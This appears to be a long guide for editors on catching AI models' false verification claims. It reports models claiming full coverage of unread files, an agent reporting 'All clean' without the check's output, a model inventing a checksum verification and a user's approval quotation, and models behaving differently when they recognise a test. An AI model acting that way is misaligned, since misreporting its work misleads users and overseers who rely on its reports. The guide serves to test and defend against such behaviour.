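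A search of the papers confirms the inventions, but their cause is unclear. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web addresses instead of the papers' text, and they acknowledge that the papers may have failed to load. If so, the model was answering about material it couldn't see, as o3 was when OpenAI removed the images from its questions.

The batch sizes make a failed load more likely than the paper's title suggests. The 48 papers went to the model in six batches of eight. One of the "small" batches contained seven papers, and the model found 15 of 21 errors in it. One more paper seems unlikely to reduce the rate from 71% to almost nothing. The total workload might matter if all six batches shared one conversation, but a problem with fetching the papers would be a simpler explanation. The study can't show that large batches cause invention, because it used one model, one scored run for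 each type of job, and only two papers in the single-paper test.

The reports were false whatever the cause. An editor who relied on them would have had a list of imaginary errors and no warning about the real ones. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because smaller batches won't help if the links don't work.

The results from the smaller jobs also suggest that a reviewer is more likely to miss misspellings and reversed claims than absurd insertions. The model found nine of 12 absurd insertions, but only six of 12 misspellings and six of 12 reversed claims. These are small numbers, and most of the absurd insertions were "dolphin choir", so a model that found it once could look for it again. A reversed claim can do more harm than an absurd insertion, and human readers are less likely to notice it.

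### Flags that nobody planted

When Gemini reviewed a single supply-chain paper, it missed all three planted errors and reported six others. Parekh and colleagues didn't determine whether Gemini had invented those six or found real mistakes already in the paper. Published documents contain errors, so a reported error that wasn't planted may be the most useful part of the review.

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a benchmark called FIND. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency, such as a total that doesn't match its column or a reference to the wrong table, into each of 375 test documents. Most were financial and economic reports, and some were non-fiction books. The models received the text directly and had to list every inconsistency they could find, with the passages that showed it. GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors,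 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. For 78 of the documents, none of the 11 models found the inserted error.

The researchers then checked GPT-5's flags for inconsistencies they had not planted. In 50 computer science papers, they judged 136 of 196 such flags (69%) to be genuine inconsistencies that the authors had missed. One paper's results table listed an F1 score of 63.66 with a precision of 43.24 and a recall of 48.07. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one number had to be wrong. In a sample of the benchmark's own documents, an average of 52.5% of GPT-5's flags were genuine.

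The exact percentages depend on difficult judgments. Two of the study's authors initially agreed on 67.8% of the flags they graded on the computer science papers, and the financial experts initially agreed on 58.8% of theirs. Both groups settled their differences through discussion, but nobody asked the documents' authors. Even so, dismissing unplanted flags as noise would make sense only if the graders were wrong about most of the 136 flags.

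The researchers also tried the models on a draft of their own paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that the abstract mentioned 196 suggestions, while the averages in a table implied about 208. The mismatch was real but wasn't a mistake. The researchers had left out 12 suggestions that matched errors they already knew about, and the abstract didn't explain this.

If a model flags an error that nobody planted and quotes words that aren't in the document, it has invented or misquoted its evidence. If the words are there, the model may have found a real error, found a mismatch that has a good explanation, or misunderstood the text. A string match can check whether the words are there, but someone who understands the document has to decide among those three possibilities.

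A model that finds unexpected errors may still miss many that people have found. GPT-5 found 12 of 25 errors that computer science researchers had corrected in later versions of their papers. In 45 financial reports whose known errors were mostly in long tables, the best models found only 7% to 11% of the errors. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but a model finding no errors is weak evidence that a document is sound.

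### How much to review at once

In FIND, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 2.6 percentage points for each extra 10,000 tokens of document, after controlling for document type and error type. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found a steeper decline in financial documents. Error-detection scores were between 58% and 60% on short research reports, 29% on legal documents and under 10% on bond prospectuses. Long documents also differ from short ones in other ways, so length may not explain the whole decline, but both results are a reason to give the model a document in smaller portions.

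When a request contains several documents, a model's decision about one can also depend on which others are included. *Judged in Company* (2026) had models grade items in batches of 25 and then regrouped the same items. Between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed with the grouping, although overall accuracy changed much less. An overall score can hide such changes. In one set of studies in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), working in batches raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, but the model also switched 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those switches were right.

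Models can also confuse the documents in a batch. In *Large Language Models for Analyzing Enterprise Architecture Debt in Unstructured Documentation* (2026), a model reviewed ten documents together and supported a finding about one of them with a sentence from another. A search of the whole batch would find that sentence and wrongly confirm the finding, so the search has to cover only the file the model named.

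*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reports that most models stayed accurate when sorting up to 100 short social media posts in one request. Their accuracy fell when they had to apply many sets of categories at once, but not when a prompt of the same length had fewer categories. Sorting posts is much easier than finding a contradiction in a contract, but the result suggests that an editor should limit the number of things a model looks for as well as the amount of text. For example, one request could cover dates and amounts, and another defined terms.

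No study here establishes a safe batch size for document review. The screening study recommends running a sample of items individually and comparing the results with the batch. An editor can do this with five or ten documents before deciding how to review the rest.

### Getting the coverage list from the log

If you ask a model which files it read, its answer is another verification claim. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to open each file individually. Under the default conditions, none of them did so in any session. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then processed the files together. When Shin removed the tools that allowed this shortcut, compliance rose to 74.7%.

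Nine people who read only the models' written output couldn't identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues mathematically that nobody could ever recover this information from the text alone, which is too strong as a general rule because a wrong description of a file can reveal that the model didn't read it. An editor with access to the log can check it instead of guessing. The models Shin tested are now old, and the study measured whether they followed a procedure, not whether they read the text. One command can return the full contents of 50 files, so the number of commands matters less than what they returned.

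Suppose an agent reports that it has read all 12 leases in a folder. The editor, or a short program, goes through the log and lists the text the agent received from each lease.

| Lease | What the log shows | Does it support "I read it"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | The tool returned every line | Yes |
| 9 | The tool returned the first 200 of 640 lines | Only for those lines |
| 10 | A search for "notice" returned one line | No, although OverclaimBench would count the file as touched |
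| 11 | The file's name appeared in a folder listing | No |
| 12 | The agent tried to open the file and received an error | No |

The claim is true of eight leases. The editor can send the other four back to the model, starting with lease 12, which may need a different file format. If a program builds the list, it should search the tool results for lines that occur in only one lease, as Smyth and colleagues did, because a standard clause could have come from any of them. It should also give the share of each file's lines that reached the model, so that the editor doesn't mistake a search of the file for a reading of it.

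A log can omit the results an editor needs. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a checking program on 236 files but kept only a summary line from its output, then reported "All clean". The log showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found one. An editor should look for the output itself before accepting a claim about the result.

### A procedure for reviews

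1. Have ordinary software list the files and count the lines in each. Keep this list where the model can't change it.
2. Divide the files into small batches, and split a very long document by chapter or section.
3. Put the text directly into the conversation instead of supplying links. Check that scanned pages have readable text.
4. Ask for one or two kinds of problem at a time. For each finding, require the file's name, the exact words and the reason they are a problem. For a contradiction, require both passages.
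5. Build the coverage list from the tool log, including the logs of any subagents, and compare it with the list of files. Send back whatever the model didn't receive.
6. Search the named file for the words quoted in each finding. Set aside any finding without a match until somebody has checked it by hand.
7. Read each remaining finding in its surroundings and decide whether it is a real problem.

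Pasting the text makes the coverage list much easier to produce, because the editor knows what went into the conversation. In a chat product without a log, the pasted text may be the only good record. That record becomes less reliable once the product starts summarizing the conversation, which is another reason to start a new conversation for each batch. It also doesn't prove that the model gave every page equal attention. The models in FIND were given the text and still missed many errors.

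Splitting a document can also hide inconsistencies between sections. If a contract defines "delivery date" in section 2 and uses it differently in section 30, a model given one section at a time can't detect the difference. The editor can include the definitions in every batch, or make a separate pass in which the model receives only the passages that mention a particular term or figure. A word processor's search can find those passages.

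The string match in step 6 would have rejected the claim about the telepathic squirrel. String matching can't check a finding that something is missing, such as that a lease has no notice clause, because there are no words to match. Models are also weak at noticing when something is missing. The editor should therefore search the lease for several likely terms, such as "notice", "terminate" and "end the lease", and then read the section where the clause ought to be.

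## Testing a model for false verification claims before relying on it

Most published error rates were measured on other people's documents, using models that have since been replaced. An editor who plans to use a model on a museum's annual reports, for example, will learn more from a small test on those reports, with questions whose answers the editor already knows.

### Making the test sentences

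Each test item needs a sentence and two versions of a document, one with the sentence and one without it. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The museum lent 14 paintings to galleries in Leeds." The tester deletes it from a copy, then asks the model whether the sentence appears in each version. The right answer is yes for the original and no for the copy. A model that always answers yes gets half of the individual answers right but never both answers in a pair, so it makes sense to score the pairs too.

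Deleting a sentence may not remove the fact, because the loan might also appear in a table or in the director's foreword. The editor should search the shortened version for "Leeds" before using it.

The test also needs sentences that were never in the report, since those resemble what a model might invent. The editor can make the matching version for each one by inserting it into a copy of the report. Some of these sentences should be much harder to reject than others.

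| Kind of absent sentence | Example | What a false yes might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd | "The museum lent 14 submarines to galleries in Leeds." | The file didn't load, or the model barely used it |
| Plausible | "The museum lent three sculptures to a gallery in York." | The model accepts whatever suits the document |
| True, but not in the report | "Leeds is a city in West Yorkshire." | The model answered from its training |
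| Near-paraphrase | "The museum loaned 14 paintings to galleries in Leeds." | The model matched the meaning and not the words |

When testing with a near-paraphrase, the tester leaves the original sentence in the document and has to ask whether the paraphrase appears word for word, because otherwise "yes" is a reasonable answer. Plausible sentences are easy to collect in bulk, because software can take them from last year's report and use a string match to confirm that this year's doesn't contain them.

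The editor should ask about each sentence in two separate conversations, once neutrally ("Does the report contain this sentence?") and once with a leading question ("Which page mentions the three sculptures lent to York?"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the company's pre-release tests, describes a similar test for false claims about the world. Anthropic asked about each claim directly and then in a question that assumed it was true, and gave credit only if the model rejected the claim both times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second.

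The editor can easily vary the document's length by putting the same passage in a five-page extract and in the full report. The editor can also place the passage near the start in some tests and deep in the middle in others, and record the results for each length and position separately.

### Blocking one edit

To test an agent's edit reports, the editor needs a change that fails without an error message. One way is to ask the agent for ten small changes and have a short program restore one paragraph to its original text when the agent saves the file. The editor then compares the agent's report with a diff. The agent must be able to reopen the file so that it has a fair chance of discovering the failure.

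If one of the ten changes is blocked, "I made all ten changes" is a false report. "Nine changes are in the file and one is not" is correct. "I sent ten changes but haven't checked the saved file" is also true, and the editor can count it as an abstention. Some runs should have no blocked change, to test whether the agent reports failures that didn't happen. Each run has at most one blocked change, so it counts as one test item, not ten.

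An editor who can't program can ask the model to replace a phrase that isn't in the document. This test is easier to pass, because the model can detect that the phrase is missing before it edits anything.

### Outcomes and rates

| | The sentence is in the document | The sentence is not in the document |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers yes | Correct yes | False yes |
| The model answers no | False no | Correct no |
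| The model doesn't commit itself | Abstention | Abstention |

A page number given in answer to a leading question about an absent sentence also counts as a false yes. The main rates are:

false yes rate = false yes answers ÷ all questions about absent sentences

false no rate = false no answers ÷ all questions about present sentences

The editor should report abstentions separately for present and absent sentences, and leave them in the totals above. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about absent sentences, answers yes to 10 and no to 50, and abstains on 40. Its false yes rate is 10% over all the questions and 17% over the 60 it answered. The second rate is also worth reporting because a new version that abstains less might turn some of the 40 abstentions into false yes answers.

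Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates. In this example, the test has 190 present sentences and 10 absent ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | 190 of 190 | 180 of 190 |
| Correct no | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| False yes rate | 100% | 0% |

A model that answers yes to everything is useless for finding invented text. A test with equal numbers of present and absent sentences would expose it, but overall accuracy can still hide a smaller difference between the false yes and false no rates. A model with 90% accuracy on such a test could wrongly answer yes for 20% of the absent sentences and make no errors on the present ones, or the reverse.

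Averaging across different kinds of absent sentences also hides errors. A model that accepts 15 of 75 near-paraphrases and none of 225 easier sentences has a false yes rate of 5% overall but 20% on near-paraphrases.

Anthropic's published scores for factual questions have the same problem. They subtract wrong answers from right ones and count abstentions as zero. Mythos 5 scored well above Opus 4.8 on all four sets of questions, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them because it abstained more. Someone who mainly fears false statements might reasonably prefer Opus 4.8 despite its lower scores.

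### How many sentences are enough

Suppose a model gives no false yes answers in the whole test. Its true rate may still be above zero, because the test may have missed the sentences that would fool it. If the true rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of a clean result on *n* absent sentences is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

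(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Absent sentences, with no false yes | 3 ÷ *n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

An editor therefore needs to test about 300 absent sentences, and get no false yes, to support a claim of "under 1%". Only absent sentences count towards the 300, and if the claim is about one kind of absent sentence, all 300 must be of that kind. If the editor tests 75 sentences of each kind in the table of examples and gets no false yes, the upper bound on the false-yes rate for near-paraphrases alone is 4%.

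A single false yes in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and a test with one false yes needs about 475 absent sentences to support "under 1%". The editor has to choose the number of sentences beforehand, because adding more after a bad result until the figures look acceptable gives a bound that is too low.

Asking 300 questions in a chat window is tedious, but a short program can send them through the developer's interface. A test of 30 questions is still useful for rejecting a model. If a model gave false yes answers 1% of the time, three or more would turn up in only about one such test in 300. But 30 answers without a false yes can't rule out a rate of 9%, which is far too high for checking quotations in a book.

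### Repeated runs and related sentences

A model may answer the same question differently when asked again. If a sentence has a 10% chance of getting a false yes each time, asking five times raises the chance of seeing at least one false yes to 41%. The editor can report the share of answers that were false and the share of sentences that got at least one false answer.

Asking a model about the same 30 sentences ten times shows how stable its answers are for those sentences but nothing about how it would answer for others, so it isn't equivalent to a test with 300 different sentences.

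Sentences from the same document are also related, though less closely. If one report has a confusing layout, the model may fail on several of its sentences for the same reason. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of items:

effective number = total items ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of sentences per document and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 30 sentences from each of ten reports and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 items provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, so finding no false claims only supports an error rate under 4%.

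A test that finds no false claims can't show how correlated the results from the same document are, since every result was the same. Taking a few sentences from each of many documents is better than guessing the correlation. Each question should also get its own conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one.

### Errors by the grader

For neutral questions, the editor can ask the model to begin its answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and have software count the answers. Leading questions need a free-form answer, which a person or another model has to interpret. For example, "The report discusses loans in general on page 12" might be a tactful way of saying no or a careless way of saying yes.

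If the grader catches only 80% of false yes answers, finding none in 300 sentences gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. The editor would need 375 sentences to bring the bound back to 1%. A grader can also mark good answers as false yes answers. If it does this to 1% of them, it will report about three in 300 even if the model made none.

A person should read every answer that the grader marked as a false yes, which shouldn't take long, and a random sample of the others. Sometimes the answer key will be wrong because the report contains a sentence that the editor thought was absent.

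### What Anthropic measures

Developers run much larger tests than any editor could, and some of these tests measure behavior close to false verification claims. The table combines results from the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with those from Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The figures for code summaries come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June card. In each pair, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

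| Measure | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input hallucination | Making up or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages | Significantly less in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models |
| False completion claim | Claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't | Less in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models |
| Missing reference | Inventing an answer about something that isn't there, such as an attachment the user named but didn't attach | Mythos 5: 18%; Opus 4.8: 9%; Mythos Preview: 6% |
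| Unavailable tool | Making up the output of a tool the model doesn't have | Mythos 5: 13%; Opus 4.8: 5%; Mythos Preview: 15% |
| Dishonest code summary | Failing to tell the user about failures in the work | Fable 5: 4.6%; Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% |
| Lying about its own work | A final report that clearly contradicts what the model did in training | Mythos 5.1: 0.18%; Opus 4.6: 0.59% |

Input hallucination is the measure whose definition comes closest to misreporting a supplied document. Anthropic measures it in a broad audit, in which one model plays the user, sets up files and tools, and tries to provoke bad behavior, while another model, the judge, scores the transcripts. The September audit had about 4,100 sessions. Most of the scenarios test something else, such as whether the model will help with fraud, but the judge scores every session for input hallucination. Anthropic therefore treats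 the scores mainly as a way to compare models. An editor can conclude from them that Mythos 5.1 is probably better than Mythos 5 in this respect, but can't tell how often either will misreport a contract.

The missing-reference test measures an error rate over 500 prompts. Chance would typically move Mythos 5's 18% by three or four percentage points, so the gap between it and Opus 4.8 is probably real. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 tends to attempt an answer rather than decline, which helped it on factual questions and hurt it here. A buyer who chose the model with the best factual scores would have got the one that was worse at noticing a missing attachment. The test doesn't cover a document that loads properly but lacks one sentence.

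The unavailable-tool prompts include requests to read a file that the model has no way to open. Anthropic originally built that set from prompts Opus 4.6 had failed on, so the rates are a poor guide to how a model handles ordinary requests.

Code summaries are closer to edit reports. Anthropic gave the model a record of coding work with obvious failures, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral and others began by praising the work. All the records came from cases in which an earlier model had misled the user, which makes the test harder than everyday work. But the records were shorter than those of similar failures in real use, and the model was describing work it hadn't done. Leaving out a failure counts as dishonest, so the 4.6% includes omissions as well as false claims.

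Anthropic uses a classifier to count cases of "lying about its own work" across training episodes. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the rates are probably too low, and their denominator includes many episodes in which the model had nothing to hide. The table compares the models on tasks that both trained on. Across all its training tasks, Fable 5's rate was about 0.20%. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews. These two rates have different denominators and describe very different work, and neither can be used to predict what Fable 5 would do with 20 museum reports.

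Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models, and has found a few false verification claims. When Mythos 5 couldn't find the published checksum for a software package (a code used to confirm that a file is genuine), it made up the verification. Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic says such behavior occurred in under 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The low rate is reassuring, but it includes only the cases the monitor caught, and a single invented approval can do a lot of damage.

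### The newest cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two are again one underlying model, so honesty results for Mythos are relevant to Fable, which anybody can use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on honesty in the new card. An editor considering the model should compare the card's definitions with those above before comparing any numbers.

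The model that answers may not be the one the editor chose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about biology, Anthropic has Opus 5 answer instead. Testing Fable 5.2 on museum reports therefore wouldn't cover an editor's work on biology manuscripts, where Opus 5 might be the model answering.

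OpenAI's best-documented figures for overclaimed success still come from its GPT-5 tests with missing images and broken tools. In its September 2026 card for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains how its alignment tests relate to training, which was also a concern with the GPT-5 results. It also reports that Astra's behavior is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI's announcement also gives each score as the best result from any effort setting. An editor will use one setting, and should run the test with that one.

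### When a model recognizes a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary work, and there is good reason to doubt that it always does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage safety research. In Anthropic's June card, the institute reports that every model could tell these tests from real use when asked to. It couldn't be confident that good behavior in the tests would carry over to real use.

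Anthropic later audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge decided whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a model that becomes more careful under test needs a different correction from one that becomes more reckless.

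A question about a museum's loans probably looks more like ordinary work than the audit scenarios, which are often dramatic. If a model suspects a trap, it will probably check more carefully, so the test would make it look better than it is. Absurd sentences are the most likely to reveal the test, so the editor should ask about the submarines last and in separate conversations.

A model is less likely to recognize a test that uses real requests. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it, and AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this made the model less likely to recognize an evaluation. An editor can do the same on a small scale by reusing last month's requests, including their typing errors, and changing only the document.

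The editor can also measure part of the effect of the model knowing it is being tested by telling it, in half of the conversations, that it is being tested for inventing content. If the false yes rate is much lower in that half, the model can do better than it normally does, and the rate from the other half is the one to plan around. If the rates are the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognized the test in both halves.

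The best evidence comes from claims the model makes during real work. Each time it claims that certain words are in a document, the editor can save the claim and check it with a string match. If false claims are more common in real work than in the test, the test was too easy or the model recognized it as a test, and the editor should trust the record from real work.

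## Using prompts, second models and people as checkers

A string match can confirm that a lease contains the words "30 days' written notice", but a person or a model has to judge whether "the tenant can leave with a month's warning" is a fair paraphrase, or whether the clause supports advice to a tenant who moved in last week. A careful person is usually the best checker but also the most expensive, so editors need to know how much of the checking they can safely leave to prompts and models.

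### Telling the model not to make things up

The easiest measure is to add a line to the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested one such line on four models in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts about the characters into a long text made from Balzac's novels, so that the models couldn't answer from their training. They gave each model 100 quizzes with each of two prompts, varying the length of the text and the position of the facts. Each quiz had 30 questions on facts stated in the text, conclusions that followed from those facts, and things the text never mentioned.

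Both prompts allowed the model to make clear inferences from the text. The second also told it to reply that the text didn't mention the answer if the text neither stated nor implied it, and added "Don't make it up." The table shows error rates calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Invented an answer: standard prompt | Invented an answer: with the warning | Missed a stated fact: standard prompt | Missed a stated fact: with the warning |
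|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.6% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, longest texts only | 27% | 10% | 11% | 28% |

The warning did almost nothing for Gemini and Claude, and it helped DeepSeek at little cost. GPT-5 mini invented far fewer answers but missed more facts that were in the text. On the longest texts, the warning prevented 17 inventions per 100 questions about absent facts and caused 17 more misses per 100 questions about present ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, it pays there only when more than half the questions concern things that aren't in the text. Across all lengths, the break-even point is about 28%:

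6.1 ÷ (6.1 + 15.7) ≈ 0.28

A model also makes a false statement about a document when it wrongly says the text doesn't mention something. An editor looking for invented quotations may accept more of these mistakes, but someone checking whether a contract contains a clause shouldn't.

A low invention rate can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would never invent anything. In one quiz on the longest text, with the facts clustered around the middle, GPT-5 mini found six of ten stated facts with the standard prompt and none with the warning. One quiz is weak evidence, and all four models are smaller and older than the current leading models. An editor can add the warning to half the questions in a test and compare both error rates.

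### "Are you sure?"

Many people check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in a well-known experiment from 2023, this question made ten models change 46% of their classifications on average. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer models with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, and recorded which changes were improvements.

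| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 7 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 6 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 | 10 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 12 | 77 |

A model standing by its answer may be only weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right both times on 122 questions and wrong both times on 59. If it repeated the same wrong answer in all 59 cases, 67% of the answers it stood by were right, barely more than the 65.5% of its original answers that were right. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 50%, down from 66.5%. The 67% and 50% figures are minimums, since the paper doesn't report how often a model swapped one wrong answer for another.

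A changed answer is no easier to interpret. Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" changed whether its answer was right in 78 cases, and in 72 of them the answer went from right to wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, seven of nine such changes went from wrong to right. The wording of the challenge also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when asked if it was sure, but gave up 93 right answers when told it was wrong.

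In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback from the user. On moral questions, how readily a model gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how readily it gave way to a bare challenge. An editor who knows how a model reacts to "I think it's on page 4" therefore can't predict from that how it will react to "Are you sure?"

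Huang and Zhang also checked whether the models recalculated their answers to arithmetic problems. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without pushback, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without recalculating, and when presented with an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would not reveal this difference between the two models.

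The new calculation made Sonnet's second answer useful. For a question about a document, the equivalent is a passage copied from the source, which software can check. "Copy the sentence that supports this" is therefore a better follow-up than "Are you sure?"

### Checking again in a fresh conversation

In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed a more systematic self-check called chain-of-verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them separately so that the draft can't influence the answers, and then revises. This reduced made-up content in the models of the time, but the model still answered the test questions from its own knowledge. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) cites a later finding that models rarely improve their reasoning without outside feedback.

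In the main experiment, Tran put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tried different follow-ups. Asking it to answer again corrected no errors and made five right answers wrong. Telling it "I think that's wrong" corrected 12 errors but made 71 right answers wrong. On 81 questions the model was wrong twice in a row, and asking again in a fresh conversation corrected none of them. This was nearly inevitable, because Tran generally had the models choose the likeliest next word every time, so the same question in a new conversation should produce much the same answer. Letting the model abstain didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also on 62% of those it had got right twice.

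New evidence worked much better. Tran gave four models one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer could also turn up to 70% of right answers into wrong ones. An editor who asks for a recheck should therefore supply the passage and make sure it is the right one.

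*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing a document in a new session helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 artificial documents with 150 planted errors. A second review did better in a new session than in the session that had produced the document, but the new session had no clear advantage over a single review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives F1 scores of 28.6% for the new session and 27.1% for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. It also describes a follow-up in which another round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

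Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort and removes the model's earlier statements, so it is still a sensible habit. But both kinds of review scored below 30%, which is too low to rely on.

### When a second model helps

A second model is useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

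*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 13% of false claims and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1.7% of the claims. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 7.3%. If they always miss the same claims, the second checker catches nothing the first missed, and the figure stays at 13%.

Checkers' mistakes are likely to be somewhat correlated because models learn from much of the same text and some errors are hard for any reader to catch. For example, all 11 models in the FIND benchmark missed the same 78 inserted errors. Checkers also fail together when none of them has the source, which may be what happened with the *Noland* brief.

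An editor can plant 100 errors in a document and count how many two models both miss. If each model misses 13 and their misses are unrelated, about two errors should get past both. If nine or ten do, the editor would do better to spend the money for the second model on a person. Choosing a second model from another company may reduce the overlap, but the editor would have to run the test again to find out by how much.

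The second model needs the claim and the source passage, including the sentences around any quotation in case they add a condition. It doesn't need the first model's reasoning or its assurance that the claim is sound.

There is some evidence that showing the reasoning behind an answer can protect an error. Huang and Zhang made it appear that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already given a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, either as a bare number or with a detailed calculation containing one mistake. Two kinds of challenge got the model to abandon the wrong answer less often when the calculation was included, by 29 and 41 percentage points. The test used only 21 problems, a follow-up gave less clear results, and the text appeared as the model's own work rather than a colleague's. Still, leaving the reasoning out takes no extra work. Checkers should also work separately, since *Who Flips?* (2026)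 cites research in which a single adversarial participant in a group of models made the others agree on wrong answers more often.

The veterinary study described earlier tested model judges in roughly this way. Kartáč and colleagues gave them individual claims with the cited excerpts and asked whether the excerpts supported each claim. Three veterinary annotators, including at least one practitioner, had answered the same question for each of nearly 5,000 claims. The best judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, reached 0.72, and the weakest judge reached 0.40.

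The experts' agreement with one another was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no judge could have matched all of them. The experts were generally stricter than the models, and the weakest judges were far too lenient. A model's verdict of "supported" therefore deserves more suspicion than a verdict of "not supported". Judges also did much worse when they gave a whole passage a single score, which is another reason to check each fact separately.

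A good request to a second model is "List every number, date, condition and conclusion in this sentence, and copy the words from the passage that support each one. If nothing supports it, say so." Software can then confirm that the copied words are in the passage, and a person can go straight to the items without support.

### What citations do to human readers

People can judge meaning better than software can, but they may not check the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random pages from other people's questions.

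Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268), so participants did respond to whether the citations were relevant. But they checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), even though moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

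Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they can't show whether checking lowered trust or doubtful people were more likely to check. They also treated the ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

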